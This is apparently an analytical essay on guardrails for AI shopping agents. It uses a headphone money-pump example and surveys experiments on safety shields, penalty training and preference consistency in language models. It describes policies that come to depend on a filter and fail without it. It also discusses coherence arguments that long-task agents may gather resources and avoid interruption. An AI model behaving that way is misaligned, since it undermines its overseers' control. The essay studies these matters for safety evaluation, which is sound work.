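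Training inside guardrails need not make the composite of model and guardrails perform worse. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. The best policy learned inside such a filter, when it runs through the same filter, gets as much reward as the best policy that is safe by itself, because a safe policy passes through the filter unchanged and so is never ruled out. But the theorem covers only the policy and filter together, not how the policy would behave without the filter. In the headphone example, a model that keeps proposing the swap and one that keeps C are equally good by this standard.

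Penalizing blocked proposals gives the model an incentive to avoid them. In this example any penalty is enough, because proposing the swap has no benefit to offset it. But the model then learns to avoid what the guardrail blocks, which may differ from what is bad for the principal.

The earlier $10 price rule shows how this can go wrong. It rejected C whenever A was on offer, although the model consistently ranked C over B over A. If the developer penalizes the model during training for each rejected proposal, the model learns to propose A when only A and C are on offer. It still proposes B over A and C over B, since the rule allows both. The model's own choices now form a cycle, which it may keep after the principal removes the rule.

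### Removing a filter, or adding one late

Experiments with games and robots show how much a model can come to depend on a filter. The closest to the blocked trade is in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which uses a two-player version of the video game Snake. The strict version of the filter, or shield, blocked any move that carried more than a 1% risk of a collision within the next several steps. Some agents trained without a shield and some with one. Others also received a reward of −100 for every move that the shield ruled out, as much as they lost for losing a game. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one:

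| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, with penalty | 741 | 925 |

The four agents performed about equally well with the shield on, so testing an agent and the shield together would have shown almost nothing about how the agents differed. With the shield off, the agent that had trained behind it without penalties won 172 fewer games than the one that had trained unprotected. Adding penalties during training with the strict shield recovered only 78 of those wins. One likely reason is that the penalties applied to moves that might cause a collision several steps later, while the unprotected agent learned from actual collisions.

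Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found a much larger effect with simulated drones flying a figure eight. Their filter replaced each unsafe command with a nearby safe one, and the drone lost reward in proportion to the square of the correction, scaled by a penalty weight. The maximum score was 250.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
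| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

At the two lowest penalty weights, the drone trained with the filter flew well with it but could barely follow the path without it. The filter had corrected its commands throughout training, so the drone could score well without learning to fly safely by itself. A weight of 10 was enough to prevent this on average, though scores varied widely. Unlike the headphone penalty, this one conflicted with the reward for following the path, which may be why its size mattered so much.

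The scores measure only how closely the drones followed the path. Part of the path lay slightly outside the safety limits, so a drone that ignored the limits could score higher. This helps explain why the drone trained without a filter did better once the filter was off. Without the filter, every version broke the limits, although higher penalties led to fewer violations. A high score without the filter is not evidence that the drone had learned to stay within the limits.

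Developers could also remove the filter gradually while training continues. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), the chance that the filter, called a shield, would act fell from 100% to zero during training. Agents trained this way still committed some safety violations, but fewer than agents that never had a shield. This fits the headphone example, where the model could learn what the blocked swaps would cost only if the filter let some of them through.

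Adding a filter only after training causes a different problem, because it can make an agent safer but worse at its task. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made simulated four-legged robots race for each other's touchdown lines. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Adding a filter to four kinds of finished policy raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a version with separate attackers and defenders, the late filter lowered the win rates of three of the four, in one case from 68.1% to 46.0%. The policies kept proposing unsafe moves, and the filter's frequent interventions disrupted their play.

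A policy trained with the filter won 76.5% of its games in the first version. Wu and colleagues also measured how far the strongest opponent in their tests could get ahead of each policy, the nearest equivalent here to how much a shop could extract from a buyer. That opponent's wins exceeded its losses by 11% of games against the policy trained with the filter, and by 54% to 75% against the others. Training inside a guardrail can therefore make the composite much harder to exploit. But Wu and colleagues always ran this policy with its filter, so the result doesn't show how exploitable the policy would be alone.

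### Penalties for language-model agents

Developers often train language-model agents by having them attempt the same task several times and comparing the results. Li and Shi (2026) explain in *RLVP* that an attempt affects the model only if its reward differs from the average across those attempts. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the headphone exchanges. In each, it trades from A to C and earns 8. In two of them, it then proposes swapping C for A, which the guardrail blocks. The blocked proposals don't change the reward, so training doesn't discourage them. A penalty of 1 for making a blocked proposal changes the rewards to 7, 7, 8 and 8, and training favors the attempts that stopped at C. But if the model proposes the swap in all four attempts, each earns 7 and the penalty has no effect. A model with a strong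 enough preference for the swap might never try stopping at C. Li and Shi guard against this by including a few demonstrations of the permitted behavior early in training.

Li and Shi tested penalties for breaking rules on small language models doing system administration and customer service tasks. The rules included checking that conditions were met before acting and not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Models trained only on outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt. When Li and Shi added a penalty for each violation and credit for complying, violations almost disappeared and the models still solved the tasks.

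They also used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents run real commands on a computer. The penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The success rate was about 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. But when training included the penalty and no reward for success, the models stopped acting, and their success rate fell to zero in every run.

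These experiments show that penalties can teach a language model a rule. They are weaker evidence of what a model learns when it trains behind a guardrail, because Li and Shi penalized violations but did not block them.

A model can keep repeating a failed action when neither the reward nor the conversation reflects the failure. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found that about 70% of dialogues in one training setup contained an exactly repeated tool call, because nothing in the conversation recorded that the earlier call had failed. A guardrail that silently drops blocked swaps would likewise give a model little reason to try something else.

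*The Cost of Failure* (2026) points out that training on outcomes alone gives two attempts with the same outcome the same reward, however many of their tool calls failed. It adds a second score, the share of tool calls that were valid. If a blocked swap counted as invalid, a model that traded from A to C in two swaps and then proposed A would score two thirds, while a model that stopped at C would score 1. But this score doesn't measure whether a trade was worth making. With no guardrail to block the last swap, a model that went all the way around the cycle would also score 1, even though it lost $3.

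A developer could instead train the next model on records of executed trades, which would omit every blocked proposal. That may not remove the tendency behind the proposals. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) found that deleting unwanted actions from synthetic training records barely changed the behavior models learned from those records, although the experiment used imitation, not reinforcement learning.

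## What the composite's behaviour says about the model's goals

A model trained inside guardrails may have become consistent, kept its preference cycle, or merely learned to avoid whatever the guardrail blocks. In all three cases, the principal could own the same headphones and have paid the same fees. Tests of how consistent models are without guardrails help us judge which case is likely.

### How consistent are models by themselves?

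*Utility Engineering* provides the best-known evidence that preferences become more consistent as models grow. It tested 23 language models on choices between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. It presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often a model picked each option, then sampled sets of three outcomes to see how often the choices formed a cycle. Cycles became rarer as models grew, appearing in less than 1% of sets for the largest models, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce.

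Larger models also came closer to maximizing expected utility. A single list of utilities predicted more of their choices, and the utility they gave a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes.

A money pump is still possible when the rate of cycles is low. The 500 outcomes form more than 20 million sets of three, so a rate of even 0.1% would mean about 20,000 cycles, and a shop needs only one to pump money from the model. But many of these cycles may involve outcomes that the model ranks almost equally, so the shop could charge only tiny fees. The test also provides little evidence about incomplete preferences, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot leave a pair unranked.

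In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test on some of the same outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, then had models compare all seven with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of comparisons and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1%. With reasoning on, the rates rose to 58.6% and 74.3%.

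One small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, so these results do not contradict the low rate of cycles. A model could rank very different outcomes consistently and still respond erratically to small changes in one of them. But the results cast doubt on the idea that consistency simply grows with model size. Time to reason seems to matter more. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models complied with the four axioms of expected utility theory more often when they could reason before answering.

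### Several rankings in one model

*Utility Engineering* treats the remaining inconsistencies as random noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven open-weight models, using four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

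If a model's choices come from one ranking plus independent noise, they follow a recognizable pattern. For example, a model that chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time must choose A over C at least 70% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that all seven models they tested violated this condition more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

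One proposal is that such a model has several consistent rankings and draws one of them each time it chooses. The headphone buyer's three criteria show how this could produce a cycle. If the model judges by sound, battery life and comfort a third of the time each, it chooses B over A two thirds of the time, and it chooses C over B and A over C just as often.

Chawla and colleagues checked whether the extra rankings were only fitting noise by holding back some pairs and predicting the model's choices on them. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking. The largest gains were on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

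But in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, one ranking had nearly all the weight. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for the car dilemmas, the cities and the isotopes, but about three for the jokes. Its smaller predecessor, Gemma 3 12B, needed one for the jokes and about two for the car dilemmas. A single ranking also doesn't guarantee knowledge. Chawla and colleagues suspect that some models had one ranking of half-lives because they had learned too little to form several competing ones.

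Even in these nine cases, the choices broke the noise condition more than chance would explain, so the mixture doesn't account for every inconsistency. Chawla and colleagues also say they have not independently confirmed that the rankings exist inside the models, and that noise affecting several comparisons at once could produce similar choices. They claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings.

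Whether the model can be money-pumped depends on how long it keeps the ranking it has drawn. Suppose it starts with A, and each improvement is worth more than the $1 fee. If it draws one ranking and keeps it, it ends with C for $2, B for $1 or A for nothing, depending on the draw, and never pays to return to an option it gave up. If it draws a new ranking at every offer, a shop that repeats refused offers can lead it around the cycle indefinitely. Chawla and colleagues asked for one choice at a time, so their data cannot show whether a shopping agent would keep its ranking or redraw it.

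### Prices that do not add up

A shopping agent also has to judge what things are worth to someone else. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a written description of a customer's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For some questions, the models had to estimate the most the customer would pay for a single item. For others, they were given two offers and had to estimate how much the price of one would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

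A model's answers should be consistent with each other. If a customer would pay up to $400 for one flight and $460 for another, and both cost $300, the price of the second flight could rise by $60 before the customer stopped preferring it. Ford and colleagues looked for any list of dollar values that could reproduce a model's average answers. For five of the six models, no list worked in any of the nine test groups. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, no list worked in four of the nine.

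The best available list was off by an average of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, answers to the two types of question clearly favored opposite offers.

These results concern a model's judgments about a described customer, not its own preferences. A model could also rank every offer consistently and still fail the test, which requires the dollar amounts to agree. The model answered each question with no memory of its earlier answers, and the study included no people for comparison.

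The findings matter most for the no-loss rule, if the principal lets a model supply the dollar values. A fixed list of values would still stop the cycle. But if the guardrail had the model price each swap as it came up, the prices might not sum to zero around a cycle, and the rule would lose its guarantee. Ford and colleagues found such mismatches when they compared a model's direct answer about two offers with the sum of its answers along a chain between them. The share of clear mismatches ranged from 6% for Qwen to 69% for Claude Opus 4.8.

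### Does a stated preference act as a goal?

Even a consistent set of answers may not describe what a model works toward. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured seven models' preferences over outcomes such as lives saved in different countries. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices that had not been used to fit them. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition.

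Judges who could not see the promise compared the results. Work done for an outcome that the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Work written after a direct plea for effort won 76.8% of the time. Promises to fund harmful causes did make the models' work worse, which suggests that they were not just ignoring a fictional sponsor.

The experiment tested effort, whereas a purchase is much closer to the original choice test, so a model that says it prefers B to A may well buy B. But forecasts about gathering resources or resisting shutdown depend on whether a model will work to bring about what it prefers, and Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that models do. *Utility Engineering* did find that its largest models gave their highest-utility answer to over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, but those answers are still statements about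 what the model would choose.

### Three explanations for the same purchases

When each swap costs $1 and the earlier ban on swapping C for A applies, an agent that starts with A and does not look ahead swaps A for B, then B for C, and stops, having spent $2. A *consistent model* that ranks C over B over A would stop there even without the ban. A *cyclic model* would stop there because the guardrail blocks its proposal to swap C for A. A *rule-trained model* still has the cyclic preferences but has learned not to propose that swap.

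The proposals can identify the cyclic model, since it keeps asking for A. They cannot separate the other two, which make the same proposals for different reasons. To do that, the principal could change the rules or the model in a simulated shop:

| Test | Consistent model | Cyclic model | Rule-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ban, starting with A | C, $2 spent | C, $2 spent, and proposes A | C, $2 spent |
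| No ban, starting with A | C, $2 spent | Back to A for $3, then repeats | C for $2, until it learns that the ban has gone |
| Ban on B to C instead, starting with C | C, nothing spent | B, $2 spent, and proposes C | C, until it learns the new rule, then B for $2 |
| Original ban with a known cyclic model substituted, starting with A | Same purchases, new blocked proposals | No change | Same purchases, new blocked proposals |

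These predictions are inferences from the mechanisms, not experimental results. The closest evidence is the Snake experiment, where the differences between the agents appeared only when the shield was off.

Removing the ban exposes the cyclic model's preferences at once. The rule-trained model may look consistent for a while, because a habit can outlast the rule that created it. The test therefore has to run long enough for the model to discover that the swap is now possible, or the tester has to tell it. Training the model further in the simulated shop would spoil the result, since it might learn from its losses and become consistent.

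Running the same model under a different rule is more informative, because the new rule permits the swap that the old one banned. The consistent model has no reason to make that swap. The other two eventually give up C, pay $2 and end with B, which the consistent model ranks below C.

Substituting another model tests whether the guardrail alone prevents the loss. If a model known to have cyclic preferences also stops at C, the guardrail was enough, and the fact that the original model avoided the loss is no evidence that its preferences were consistent. If the substitute trades in a circle and loses money, the guardrail was not enough, and something about the original model must have helped.

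A better guardrail protects the principal more, but it also makes a clean record weaker evidence that the model is consistent. Suppose the model at first seems equally likely to be consistent or cyclic, and a shop has tried and failed 20 times to complete the circle. If the guardrail stops every attempt, a cyclic model would have the same record, so the chance that the model is consistent remains 50%. If the guardrail stops only 95% of attempts, a cyclic model would have a 36% chance of a clean record (0.95²⁰), and the chance that the model is consistent rises to 74%.

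Testers must also keep the rest of the setting the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of preferences held, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. In a second experiment, on rankings of countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the small Llama 3.1 8B the least. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that models could be coherent about the economic content of a choice and still respond to irrelevant features.

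If the principal moves her model from a shopping app to a procurement system with different rules, the model's purchases may change because of the new setting. She could check by also running the model under the old rules in the new system.

### Can any behavior count as pursuing a goal?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more general objection to reading goals from consistent behavior. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces it to two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. An agent can therefore maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. Grace's example is a creature twitching on the ground, which maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

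The objection is valid and applies to a composite as much as to a model, but Grace replies that coherence arguments need only make some behavior more likely. As with the gym membership, the key factor is whether the agent's own preferences conflict. She also imagines two couples, each in a parked car. The first couple is happy to stay. The second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually.

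In the comments under Grace's essay, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody has adequately defined these internal preferences. He compared expected utility to a game character's health points, which are useful within the game but a poor guide to how a liver works. Grace acknowledges that the definition is unclear. The tests in the simulated shop avoid part of this difficulty because they measure what a model does under several sets of rules. If only headphones and money matter, no utility function fits a model that pays to trade in a circle once the ban is lifted.

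In his reply, Shah accepted that the argument works if one assumes that an agent cares about fairly simple things, but he denied that mathematics alone shows that an intelligent system must care about anything. Grace then distinguished *weakly* having goals, meaning some drive toward something at least some of the time, from *strongly* having them, meaning pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. They agreed that coherence arguments could explain why an agent would move from weakly to strongly having goals, though neither knew how powerful that pressure would be.

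A shopping model with cyclic preferences that wants better headphones and more money has goals in the weak sense. This pressure could therefore change such a model, if something makes the model itself worse off for being inconsistent.

### When the rules change and the model does not

Grace expects reformed systems to keep roughly their original aims, with less internal conflict. If she is right, coherence would be useful for predicting goals. Her example is a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one. After reform, it will probably value a red ball at about 12 blue ones, and is much less likely to start wanting to ride a dolphin. She also expects it to pursue its aims more forcefully, because it wastes less.

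Suppose the creature's owner instead adds a guardrail that stops it from giving more than 12 blue balls for a red one or accepting fewer than 12 for one. The composite now trades much as the reformed creature would, and it no longer loses blue balls by buying at 15 and selling at 10. Grace's reply carries over in that respect, because the composite wastes less and pursues an aim more effectively.

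But the creature has not changed. It would still accept a price of 15, so the conflict is now between the creature and the rule. The composite resembles the car with the quarreling couple, and it may behave very differently when the rule is removed. The owner also chose the figure of 12, and the composite would have been just as orderly if she had chosen 10 or 15.

The same is true of the headphones under the no-loss rule. An observer who inferred the composite's aims from its trades would learn something about the principal's values, but would be wrong to attribute those values to the model. Grace's reply gives no reason to expect the model's own aims to become more consistent, because nothing has changed them.

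A model trained on a rule does change, but in the direction the guardrail rewarded. Such training can even introduce a cycle into the preferences of a model that was consistent, as in the example of the $10 price rule. Grace's reply would fit better if the model itself had asked for the rule, as Ulysses asked to be tied up.

### Consistent goals without money pumps

If a guardrail reliably prevents losses, money pumps give little reason to expect the model inside it to develop consistent goals. This argument is weaker if guardrails sometimes fail, or if they are so expensive that customers will pay for a model that doesn't need them. It also covers only the pressure that comes from exploitation, and training on long tasks could make a model consistent even if no one tried to exploit it.

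Suppose a model has a 1% chance of switching to a different aim at each step of a task, and any switch ruins the attempt. It would complete 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. If the developer rewards only completed tasks, training on the longest tasks would strongly favor attempts in which the model kept to one aim. The numbers are invented, and real agents can often recover from a detour, but wasted steps still add up over a long task.

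A spending guardrail does not remove this pressure. An agent that keeps changing its mind about which headphones to research can fail to finish the task without spending any money, and a cap on payments won't prevent that. Other outside structures, such as a fixed checklist or a separate planning program, could keep the goal stable, and the model would then have less need to do so itself.

Some indirect evidence suggests that ordinary training can produce this kind of order. *Utility Engineering* tested models on 20 scenarios in which one situation might lead to a better or worse one. In larger models, the value placed on the earlier situation depended more on where it was likely to lead, as it would for a planner. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. But the test relied on stated preferences and covered only two steps. Ajayi and colleagues did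 not find that consistency rose with size, and none of the studies above measured consistency during long tasks.

A model can also be consistent within a task without having the same goal in every task. Trhlik and colleagues' findings suggest that a model could steadily pursue one aim as a shopper and a somewhat different one as a journalist. Even so, an agent that pursues an aim adopted for one task over a thousand steps may have reason to gather resources and avoid interruption until it finishes, the behavior coherence arguments were meant to predict.

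Money-pump pressure and long-task training can therefore have different effects on the same model. The model might keep to its purpose throughout a month-long purchasing project, yet still pay to make a series of headphone trades that ends with the pair it started with, if none of its training tasks involved exchanges or if a guardrail had always blocked the last trade.
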